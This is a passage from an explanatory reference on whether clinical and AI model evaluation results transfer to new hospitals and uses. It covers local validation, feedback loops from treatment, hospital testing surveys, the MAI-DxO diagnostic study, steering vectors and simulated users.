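| Frequency of the disease | 2% to 7% | 20% to 47% | Number of cases |
| Specificity | 95% to 97% | 20% to 29% | Mostly the number of alerts |
| Share of cases that are severe | 25% to 50% | 17% to 20% | Severity of each case |

The frequency of the disease matters most, so the hospital should count its cases first. It can check specificity almost as easily. When a disease is rare, nearly all alerts are false alarms, so the hospital can estimate specificity from the number of alerts while the model runs silently, before confirming any diagnoses. About 1,800 encounters are enough to estimate an alert rate of 5% to within 1 point. The hospital can measure severity later because it hardly affects the answer.

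If the hospital wanted to know what share of cases the test would miss, it would need to record the severity of cases first instead, because that share depends on severity and not on how common the disease is.

This partly answers Youssef and colleagues' objection that nobody can measure how similar two populations are. The hospital only needs to measure the differences that affect its question, not overall similarity. It can still leave out an S node that belongs in the diagram, but silent running can catch that mistake. If 12% of patients trigger an alert when the diagram predicts 6%, something is missing from the diagram.

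### Detecting change at seven Toronto hospitals

Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts for the Responsible Deployment*, studied how hospitals could notice a change before they know patients' outcomes. They used the records of 143,049 patients on the general medicine wards of seven Toronto hospitals between 2010 and 2020. Their neural network predicts each day whether a patient will die in hospital within two weeks. The researchers simulated its use by training it on records up to 2018 and testing it on later ones, and no hospital used it on patients during the study.

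Their monitoring method tests, without using outcomes, whether the model's predictions differ between two groups of patients by more than chance would explain. The groups might be patients from the past two weeks and patients from an earlier period.

The method found no shift when two hospitals switched to a more sensitive test for troponin, a sign of heart damage. But it did find shifts when staff at another hospital changed how many tests they ordered for BNP, a sign of heart failure, and for D-dimer, a sign of blood clots. These shifts lowered the model's AUROC by 0.12 for patients with respiratory diseases.

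The timing of a check also mattered. The researchers found no shift when they compared the whole pandemic period with the period before it, but with 14-day windows they found one in April 2020, during the first wave. A hospital that checked once a year could have missed it.

Models carried over from academic to community hospitals but not the other way round. Training on all seven hospitals raised AUROC by 0.04 at both kinds of hospital, and models first trained on community data raised it by slightly more, 0.05, at community hospitals. But the more community data the researchers used to fine-tune a model, the worse it performed at academic hospitals. Tuning a model to one setting can make it less suitable for others, so a neighbour's tuned version may work less well for a hospital than the original.

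Subasri and colleagues also found that retraining the model when the monitor detected a shift worked better than retraining it at fixed intervals. They report that retraining after detected shifts raised AUROC by 0.44 during the pandemic compared with not updating the model. That figure is hard to believe and may be a misprint. AUROC can't exceed 1, so the unchanged model would have had to score 0.56 or less. The gains from different training strategies were also only about a tenth as large. The researchers seem to have chosen the best update settings using the same period in which they measured the gain, which would make the gain look larger.

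Like any method that doesn't use outcome data, the monitor can't detect a change in how inputs relate to outcomes, so a hospital still has to check outcomes from time to time.

### When staff act on the predictions

Outcomes are harder to interpret once staff use the model. Suppose a hospital with 1,000 patients adopts the vendor's corrected model for predicting death within a year. Of the 200 patients aged 75 or older, 30% would die under ordinary care, and the model predicts this correctly. Of the 800 younger patients, 5% die. Doctors give every patient with a predicted risk above 20% a treatment that halves the risk, so 30 older patients die instead of 60.

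The model has helped doctors save 30 lives. These patients count as false alarms, so the model's AUROC has fallen from 0.72 to 0.62, and its predicted death rate for older patients is twice the observed rate.

If the hospital responded by retraining the model on the new data, the model would predict a risk of 15% for older patients, which is below the threshold for treatment. If doctors then stopped treating them, 30 more would die each year. This is a serious problem for any plan to keep retraining a model on local outcomes, such as the one Youssef and colleagues propose.

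The opposite can also happen. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical clinic that gives radiotherapy to everyone with end-stage cancer. To spare some patients the side effects, the clinic decides to treat only those with the longest predicted survival. Its model predicts survival from how fast the tumour grows, and patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner. But these tumours also respond better to radiotherapy, so the clinic stops treating the patients who benefit most.

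Suppose that 60% of patients with slow-growing tumours live at least six months, with or without radiotherapy. Among patients with fast-growing tumours, 40% live that long with radiotherapy and 20% without it. If the clinic has 100 patients of each kind, the new policy causes 20 more deaths within six months, but the model's AUROC rises from 0.60 to 0.71 because the two groups' outcomes now differ more.

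*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a similar danger with ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood of patients whose lungs have failed. If a hospital denies ECMO to everyone with a predicted survival below 10%, stem-cell transplant patients may never receive it. Their survival could then fall further, and nobody would notice if better ECMO technology had made the treatment worthwhile for them.

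Van Amsterdam and colleagues work out when a change in AUROC indicates harm. They assume that the model adds one yes-or-no characteristic to the treatment decision, that doctors previously treated either everyone or no one, and that the mix of patients stays the same.

| New policy | Earlier policy | If AUROC rises | If AUROC falls |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Treat patients likely to do well | Treat everyone | Harm | Benefit |
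| Treat patients likely to do well | Treat no one | Benefit | Harm |
| Treat patients at high risk | Treat everyone | Benefit | Harm |
| Treat patients at high risk | Treat no one | Harm | Benefit |

The radiotherapy clinic is in the first row and the hospital with the death model is in the last. Real treatment policies are rarely this simple. Van Amsterdam and colleagues suggest using the table to look for past harm from a model that a hospital introduced without a proper test, but they don't recommend it for monitoring new models.

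They also prove that if a model is well calibrated both before and after it changes who gets treated, the change made no difference to the outcome. In the hospital example, the predictions for older patients would have remained correct only if the treatment had not affected their outcomes. A hospital that requires a model to stay calibrated may therefore reject models that help patients.

All this applies to outcomes that treatment can change. If an alert detects sepsis that has already developed, faster treatment may prevent death without changing whether the patient had sepsis, so the alert can help and remain accurate. But the alert will appear more accurate than it is if it prompts clinicians to place the orders used to define a sepsis case, as may have happened in the tests of Epic's second model.

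### Designs that allow for feedback

Van Amsterdam and colleagues think the best test is a *cluster-randomised trial*, in which some doctors, chosen at random, can see the model's predictions and others can't. The difference between the two groups' average patient outcomes shows whether using the model helps. If the hospital also runs the model on the second group's patients but keeps the predictions hidden, it can measure the model's accuracy on patients whose care the model didn't influence. A hospital that plans to introduce a model everywhere could still switch it on ward by ward in random order, and compare the wards that have it with those that don't yet.

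Comparing outcomes before and after a hospital introduces a model is much less reliable. In the EuroSCORE data, deaths after heart surgery fell by about a third over ten years. Any tool introduced at the start of that period could have appeared to save many lives.

When a trial isn't possible, researchers can use models that predict outcomes under a specified treatment, the kind that Boyer and colleagues' method evaluates. These models' predictions still mean the same thing when doctors change whom they treat.

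Few hospitals could run a large enough trial alone. A trial of the hypothetical sepsis alert would need more than 20,000 patients per arm, and more still if it randomised doctors or wards instead of patients. This is another reason not to replace evidence from many sites with local tests. A hospital can measure a model's accuracy during silent running, but it will usually need other hospitals' help to find out whether the model saves lives.

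### How many hospitals test locally

The best figures on local testing come from a yearly survey of American hospitals. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) reports that 71% of hospitals used predictive AI within their record systems in 2024, up from 66% in 2023. The table shows the share of those hospitals that evaluated their models.

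| Evaluation | 2023 | 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy, at least a few models | 80% | 82% |
| Accuracy, most or all models | 63% | 71% |
| Bias, at least a few models | 73% | 74% |
| Bias, most or all models | 44% | 57% |
| Monitoring after introduction, at least a few models | Not asked | 79% |
| Monitoring after introduction, most or all models | Not asked | 58% |

*New study analyzes hospitals' use of AI-assisted predictive tools* (McDill, 2025) reports much lower figures from a team led by Paige Nong at the University of Minnesota, which found that 61% of hospitals using predictive models tested the models' accuracy in 2023 and 44% tested for bias. These figures seem to count only hospitals that tested most or all of their models, so the apparent rise from 61% to 82% isn't real.

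Even the higher figures don't show that hospitals test models well. About half of the hospitals responded, and they described their own practice. According to *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals*, the 2024 survey question covered evaluation using data from the "hospital or health system", so a small hospital could answer yes if its parent organisation had tested the model on patients at a large hospital in another city. The answers also don't show how many cases a hospital used or whether it acted on the results.

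Hospitals were more likely to test their models if they had more money, belonged to a larger system or built the models themselves. The Association of Health Care Journalists' *Hospitals don’t always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says* lists reasons that Nong's team suggested for skipping a thorough evaluation, including cost, a lack of technical skill or financial incentive, and a belief that nobody requires one. Nong worries that poorer and rural hospitals buy models designed for patients quite unlike their own. Local testing is most needed at these hospitals, which are also the least able to do it.

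Chang and colleagues found that 74% of hospitals using predictive AI held more than one group accountable for evaluating it, and a quarter named four. This may mean that several groups check each model, or that each group leaves the checking to the others. The title of *Managing a "responsibility vacuum" in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare*, an interview study, suggests that the second is a real concern. The study's interviewees commonly reported that models lost accuracy as conditions changed.

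The 2025 survey gives newer figures on use but not on testing. Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026), in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, report that 69% of hospitals used predictive AI and 77% used generative AI. The 69% isn't comparable with the earlier 71%, because it includes models outside the record system. The most common use of any AI was writing notes from recorded conversations between doctors and patients, at 73% of hospitals. A note has no single outcome to check, so the sample-size formula above applies only after a hospital has defined what counts as an error. *Moving beyond the benchmarks* argues that general-purpose models still need testing in the place where a hospital will use them and on the task it will use them for.

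### Rules and guidance in late 2026

In the United States, guidance on local testing is mostly voluntary. In September 2025 the Joint Commission, which accredits most American hospitals, published guidance with the Coalition for Health AI, a group of health systems and technology companies. The guidance encourages hospitals to ask whether a vendor tested its tool on patients like theirs and to monitor the tool once it is in use.

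Hospitals can test a model on their own patients more easily if vendors disclose how they built and tested it. From January 2025, a US federal rule required makers of certified health record systems to give users this information about the predictive models they supply, including any external validation. In December 2025 the health department proposed removing the requirement. Without the information, a hospital can't compare its patients with those in the vendor's test, let alone draw a selection diagram.

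The same month, the department asked for comments on how to speed up the use of AI in clinical care. The Federation of American Hospitals (2026) was among those that replied. AMIA, the American society for medical informatics, asked for rules that depend on risk, with thorough evaluation of high-risk tools before and after introduction, validation and monitoring for moderate-risk ones, and lighter oversight for tools that only organise work.

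The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, is working on how to monitor AI devices after release. According to Health Data Management, Schabacker said in November 2026 that ECRI had received an FDA contract to help develop a framework for evaluating these devices in everyday use. ECRI is looking for hospitals to take part, and Schabacker gave no timetable or budget. ECRI has also extended its network for reporting medical device problems to cover AI, and has begun to receive reports. Shared measurements from many hospitals could supply the evidence that small hospitals can't collect themselves, if the framework records both how well each device performs and how the hospitals differ.

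The European Union's AI Act comes closer to legally requiring that models be tested for the setting where they will be used. Article 10 requires the data used to train and test a high-risk system to reflect, as far as its purpose requires, the particular geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting where the developer intends it to be used. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the duties for some high-risk systems to December 2027 and for others to August 2028. Article 10 applies to developers, who could comply by using data from similar hospitals, so it doesn't require each hospital to test a model on its own patients.

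## Stating AI claims with their conditions of transfer

Unlike a sepsis model, which does one job with a known set of inputs, a general-purpose model such as the one behind a chatbot does many jobs for many kinds of people. Developers often report its ability as a score on a fixed set of test questions, but the score alone doesn't show which differences between the test and a real use would change how well the model performs. Developers could help by publishing, with each result, the conditions under which they expect it to carry over.

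### A seven-part statement

The form below groups these conditions into seven parts. It is this reference's synthesis, not an established standard. The last column applies it to the hypothetical sepsis alert and the hospital with a slow night pharmacy.

| Part | What to state | Sepsis alert |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Quantity | The exact figure claimed, and any comparison behind it | Change in mortality with the alert on instead of off |
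| Source | Where the result comes from | The hospital that ran the trial |
| Target | Where someone wants to use it | The hospital with the slow pharmacy |
| Mechanisms that may differ | Every place where a selection node belongs | How antibiotic timing responds to the alert |
| Absorbing variables | What to hold fixed so that these differences no longer matter | Antibiotic timing, plus severity if doctors treat the sickest first |
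| Target data | What to measure in the target | Antibiotic timings, by severity, in a short pilot |
| Refutation | What observation would show that the transfer fails | Equally ill patients treated equally fast die at different rates in the two hospitals |

Stating exactly which quantity was measured can change the claim. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee, 2026) describes an experiment by Bastani and colleagues with nearly a thousand high-school students. Access to GPT-4 improved the students' results while they practised mathematics, but after the researchers took it away, the students did worse than the control group. Whether GPT-4 "improves results in mathematics" therefore depends on whether students have it during the test.

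Transportability theory contributes mainly the fourth and fifth parts. Researchers who follow the guidelines for AI trials already name the population, task and organisation to which their findings should apply, but someone in a different organisation also needs to know what to measure there. The seventh part matters because a developer who never said what would count against a claim can blame every failure on the new site.

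Mukundan and colleagues propose a broader document, the *Validity Case*, for AI systems that affect people's rights or opportunities. In it, an institution would explain what a system's outputs mean, why the evidence applies to the people concerned, who must respond to challenges and when to stop relying on the system. The seven-part statement covers only whether the evidence applies. In one of their examples, a model predicts how long job applicants would stay, and managers read a low score as a lack of diligence. The prediction could carry over perfectly to a new group of applicants and still provide no evidence of their diligence.

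Experimenters disagree about how much of this to write down. *From More to Better* (Chou, Schultzberg and colleagues, 2026) reports the views of a group from universities and technology companies. The group agreed that organisations should keep records that help others interpret an experiment, such as who the users were and which model version they had. Some members wanted to require hypotheses or causal diagrams before each test, but others expected this to produce false precision and careless answers from annoyed colleagues. A short form reduces this problem, especially if it accepts "unknown" as an answer.

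### Microsoft's diagnostic study

In October 2026 Microsoft published a study in *Science* of a system called MAI-DxO, which it announced under the title *Building Medical Superintelligence*. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) gives the figures. On 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, MAI-DxO found the expected diagnosis 83% of the time. Physicians scored 36% with textbooks and online references, and 22% without them. On a separate set of more typical emergency cases, MAI-DxO scored 80% and physicians 47%.

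An earlier version of the paper, *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), describes the simulation. Each case starts with a summary of two or three sentences. The physician or AI system can then ask questions, order tests or commit to a diagnosis. A language model called the Gatekeeper has the full case file and reveals a finding only in response to a specific request. If the file lacks a requested result, the Gatekeeper makes up a plausible one, because answering "not available" would hint that the request was off track. Physicians reviewed 508 of its responses and flagged eight, none of which they thought gave away the diagnosis.

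A second language model scores each diagnosis from 1 to 5. A score of 4 or more counts as correct, meaning that treatment would be largely the same as with the true diagnosis. Physicians worked through the cases by typing to the same Gatekeeper. MAI-DxO has a language model play five doctors, one of whom argues against the leading diagnosis and another of whom objects to expensive tests.

Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026) reported that the system was more than twice as accurate as general physicians on complex cases, a lead of 47 percentage points. On the emergency cases it was 1.7 times as accurate, a lead of 33 points. Neither the ratio nor the difference held across the two halves of the study, so a hospital has no reason to expect either figure on its own wards.

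### What would license a claim about a real ward?

Suppose a hospital wants to know how much more accurate MAI-DxO would be than the doctors on a general ward. The statement might look like this:

| Part | Entry |
| --- | --- |
| Quantity | Share of patients MAI-DxO diagnoses correctly, minus the share the ward's doctors do |
| Source | Simulated hard cases and emergency cases, diagnosed by typed chat |
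| Target | Everyone admitted to the ward in the next six months |
| Mechanisms that may differ | Mix of illnesses, patients' answers, speed and availability of tests, help available to doctors |
| Absorbing variables | Type of case, completeness of the patient's account, waiting time for each test, whom the doctors consulted |
| Target data | Conversations between patients and the system, test times, doctors' independent diagnoses, confirmed diagnoses after follow-up |
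| Refutation | On similar cases with equally complete accounts, accuracy differs clearly from the simulation's |

The mix of illnesses raises a positivity problem. Nori and colleagues acknowledge that none of the journal's patients were healthy or had a harmless condition, so they could not measure how often the system finds a disease that isn't there. The emergency cases may have a similar gap. On the project's web page, *SDBench*, Nori, Daswani and colleagues describe them as close in form to discharge summaries, which hospitals mostly write for admitted patients.

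Suppose 1,000 people come to an emergency department and 700 have nothing seriously wrong. If the system diagnosed a serious disease in 10% of those 700, 70 people would face needless tests or treatment. A score calculated only from the other 300 would not include these errors.

Patients also answer differently from the Gatekeeper, which has the whole file and replies in clinical language. Mukundan and colleagues cite an experiment by Bean and colleagues in which 1,298 people worked through medical scenarios. Participants who used a language model identified the relevant conditions less accurately than those who used their usual resources, although the models did well on their own. One reason was that people gave the model incomplete information.

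Microsoft could partly prepare for this in the simulation by having the Gatekeeper withhold facts and measuring how much accuracy falls. Let x mean that the system interviews the patient, y that its diagnosis is correct, and z whether the patient's account includes every important fact. The transport formula is then the general form of the one for cholesterol:

P*(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | do(x), z) P*(z | do(x))

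Suppose the system is right 80% of the time when the patient's account is complete and 50% of the time when an important fact is missing. If patients on the ward leave out an important fact in 40% of interviews, accuracy there is 0.6 × 80% + 0.4 × 50% = 68%. The hospital needs a pilot to measure this rate of omission, because what patients mention depends on who is asking and how.

Confusion could cause the same problem here as severity did for antibiotic timing. Confused patients probably leave out more information and are harder to diagnose, so the ward would have to record confusion as well.

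Test results arrive immediately in the simulation. On a ward, biopsy results may take days, during which the patient gets worse or recovers, and some tests may not be available. Ordering one test at a time and using each result to choose the next works well only if waiting does little harm. Researchers could check whether this strategy still works by rerunning the simulation with delays and only the tests available locally, which would be much safer than trying it on patients first.

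The comparison with doctors is harder to correct. Microsoft compared its system with individual physicians and left out specialist teams, but ward doctors can ask a colleague. Access to references alone raised physicians' accuracy on the hard cases by 14 points. If colleagues helped as much on ordinary cases, the doctors would score 61% instead of 47%, and a system scoring 68% would lead them by 7 points, not 33. Reweighting can't supply the missing comparison, just as it can't for single reading in the Swedish breast screening trial.

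Evidence from real patients is closer to what the hospital needs. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) describes a study in which researchers at Harvard Medical School and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston gave an OpenAI model real emergency cases and graded its diagnoses at three moments between triage and admission. The model matched and often outperformed doctors. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, Gustavo Carneiro, an AI researcher at the University of Surrey, pointed out that the task was to give a blinded second opinion, not to make decisions in real time. Using real cases avoids made-up test results, but the study doesn't show how patients would have answered the model's own questions.

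Microsoft plans a study at Beth Israel Deaconess that would address this. Patients will talk to MAI-DxO, and researchers will compare its assessments with those that physicians make independently. The emergency cases in the simulation come from MIMIC, a database of the same hospital's records. Good results would therefore support a transfer from simulated to real patients at that hospital, but would not show whether the system works as well at another. The study would also measure only the system's performance, so showing that MAI-DxO helps patients would still require a trial.

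### Findings about a model's internal workings

Interpretability researchers study what happens inside a model when it produces an answer. One of their tools is the steering vector, a pattern they add to the model's internal activity to change its behaviour, such as by making it refuse harmful requests. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that researchers should state their findings in the language of causal inference, and they use refusal as an example to show what each kind of evidence supports.

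| Evidence | Supported claim | Unsupported claim |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Activity in one layer predicts refusal | Refusal can be read from this layer | This layer produces refusal |
| Changing the activity changes how often the model refuses | The change works under the tested conditions | It is the mechanism of refusal, or will work against new jailbreaks |
| A particular change would have made the model refuse one given prompt | The change would have worked for that prompt | The change works for other prompts |

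Joshi and colleagues cite work in which researchers could accurately read a concept from a pattern in a model's activity, but steering the model with the same pattern did not reliably change its behaviour. Joshi and colleagues name transportability as the theory that covers when a finding transfers.

The choice of test prompts limits what researchers can learn. If the sentiment and topic of the test texts always change together, researchers can't tell which of the two a pattern represents. Developers looking for stable inputs across hospitals have the same problem when every hospital prescribes aspirin the same way.

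For a steering vector, the target might be prompts in another language or longer conversations. A selection node would then point at the prompt's features, and the researcher could reweight the results by those features if the tested prompts included every kind. Running the model on the new prompts is usually simpler and, unlike a hospital trial, takes minutes. Transport formulas are therefore mainly useful for prompts nobody has yet, such as future jailbreaks. For those, the refutation entry could be "a jailbreak that works equally well with and without the vector".

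Carrying a vector over to a different model is harder to justify, because a selection diagram covers two populations that share the same variables, and the internal activity of two separately trained models need not correspond. Researchers first have to establish which pattern in the second model plays the same role as the pattern in the first. Until they do, a result from one model only gives them a good reason to try the experiment on another.

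### Simulated people

Companies can test an idea on language models playing customers or survey respondents before showing it to real people. The source population is then simulated, while the target population is real. Chou and colleagues argue that anyone who uses such results has to state the assumptions that link the two populations.

A simulation can reproduce people's average answers and still get an effect wrong. Suppose 30% of real customers buy after seeing one advertisement and 36% after seeing another. If 33% of simulated customers buy in both cases, the simulation has the right average but misses the six-point difference between the advertisements.

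The evidence Chou and colleagues review is mixed. Language models have reproduced some human patterns in political surveys and economic experiments. In one dataset, "digital twins" that each imitate a particular person predicted individuals' answers better than random guessing but reproduced only some of the experimental results found in people. Other researchers found that models understate how much members of a demographic group differ from one another, which would distort any transport formula that relies on those differences.

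Chou and colleagues suggest two checks that would fit the refutation part of the form. A company that uses simulation to predict effects should compare its predictions with the results of real experiments that were not in the model's training data. A company that uses simulation to discard weak ideas should test a random sample of the discarded ideas on real users. The group did not agree on whether simulated evidence can ever replace live experiments.

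### Ranges for a target nobody has measured

Often a developer can say which mechanisms may differ but has no transport formula, or has a formula but no data from the target to put into it. *Generalised Transportability via Causal Abstractions* (Felekis, Giampouras and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to calculate a range in both situations. The method builds on causal abstraction theory, which studies maps between causal models that describe one system at different levels of detail. It uses a special case in which the models have the same level of detail and, as in a selection diagram, only the marked mechanisms differ.

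If a map fits exactly, it carries every result from the source to the target. If none does, the method finds the map with the smallest worst-case error across all targets within a chosen distance of the source. The remaining error determines the width of the range.

Their example is a respiratory therapy that researchers tested in city hospitals and want to use in a rural region with different air and an older or younger population. To use invented numbers, suppose the therapy raises blood oxygen by 5 points in the city and each point shortens the illness by 0.4 days, for a total of 2 days saved. Doctors think rural air could change the rise in oxygen by at most 1 point in either direction, and that oxygen affects recovery in the same way everywhere. In the rural region, the therapy would then save between 4 × 0.4 = 1.6 and 6 × 0.4 = 2.4 days. If the doctors are sure the difference can only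 weaken the therapy, the range narrows to between 1.6 and 2 days.

Jalaldoust and colleagues' method for bounding a model's error lets a marked mechanism change in any way the diagram permits. Felekis and colleagues limit the size of the change, which can make the range much narrower. In their tests on simulated data and one ecological dataset, the ranges contained the true value when the limit was large enough to cover the actual change. Ranges that used a declared direction were several times narrower than those that didn't.

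Somebody has to choose the distance, and that choice can't be checked without target data. The practical algorithm also assumes that effects are linear, which describes a chatbot poorly. Still, the idea improves the fourth part of the form. It lets a developer replace "patients may answer differently" with a claim that others can test, such as "patients may leave out facts in up to 40% of interviews."

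### Open-ended use

Mukundan and colleagues raise an objection that applies to every formula containing P*(z). The fact that a developer can always write down a probability distribution over everything people might type to a chatbot is no reason to believe that future conversations will follow it. What people type depends on their own choices, the interface, the task and the model's earlier replies, and past conversations do not determine how these will combine in future.

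Hospitals have a milder version of this problem because next month's patients will mostly resemble last month's, whichever sepsis model the hospital installs. In a conversation, the user's second message responds to the model's first reply, so a new model changes its own inputs. A developer would need P*(z | do(x)), the mix of messages people send to the new model, but can't observe it before release.

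The tasks people use an AI system for can also change. In an example from Chou and colleagues, a company tests a coding agent for two weeks, mostly on routine debugging, and customers later use it to move whole programs to a new system. Positivity then fails, so reweighting the test results can't recover the agent's effect on the new task.

Models change faster than researchers can test them. Nori and colleagues designed MAI-DxO to work with any language model, and in their 2025 tests it raised accuracy by an average of 11 points across models from several developers. The standard version of MAI-DxO added only about 3 points to o3, which was the most accurate of those models on its own. The benefit of such a system can therefore shrink as the underlying model improves, so a developer can't assume that a gain measured on an older model will apply to a newer one.

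If a model's training data are unknown, the model may have seen the test cases and their answers before. Suppose it has seen 30% of the cases and gets 95% of those right, but 78% of the others. Its score is 83%, but its accuracy on new patients is 78%. Nori and colleagues checked for this by setting aside the 56 most recent cases, most of which appeared after the models' training data ended. MAI-DxO did about as well on these as on the older cases. A model trained later could have seen those 56 cases too, so researchers need new cases for each new model.

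The objection is strongest against claims about a chatbot in general, and restricting the claim to a narrow use answers it well. Mukundan and colleagues accept that a bounded workflow may justify a distribution of inputs. A hospital that uses a model only to summarise emergency visits knows where its inputs come from and can sample them, so its test results will be meaningful even if they are bad. In one study they cite, GPT-4 summarised 100 visits, and 42% of the summaries contained made-up information and 47% left out something clinically relevant, although the average potential harm was low. To keep the use narrow, the hospital has to build the restriction into the software, since a warning in the technical documentation may not change what staff do.

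When people already use a product, sampled logs show what they ask, and reviewers can measure how often the model fails. Developers can also run a new model on the same messages while users see only the old model's replies, which Chou and colleagues call shadow evaluation. This is sound for a single reply, but in a longer conversation the user's later messages respond to the old model, so the comparison becomes less informative with every turn. Logs also don't cover uses that have not started yet, so the developer has to keep sampling after release.

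A developer can also make a narrower claim. If reviewers find no serious failures in 3,000 randomly chosen conversations, the failure rate for that product and period is probably below 0.1%. For a service with a million conversations a day, that could still mean up to 1,000 serious failures a day, which may be too many. But the claim is true, and others can test it by sampling more conversations. If the developer can't justify any particular distribution of scenarios, it can report results for each scenario without averaging them.

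Adding more test questions of the same kind reduces the margin of error on a benchmark score but does not make the questions more like real use, so it does not show that the score will carry over. Balancing the test set by age, sex or language helps only if those characteristics affect the model's errors. A newer model with a higher score could still fail more often in use, even if it does better on every earlier task, because people may trust it with harder ones.
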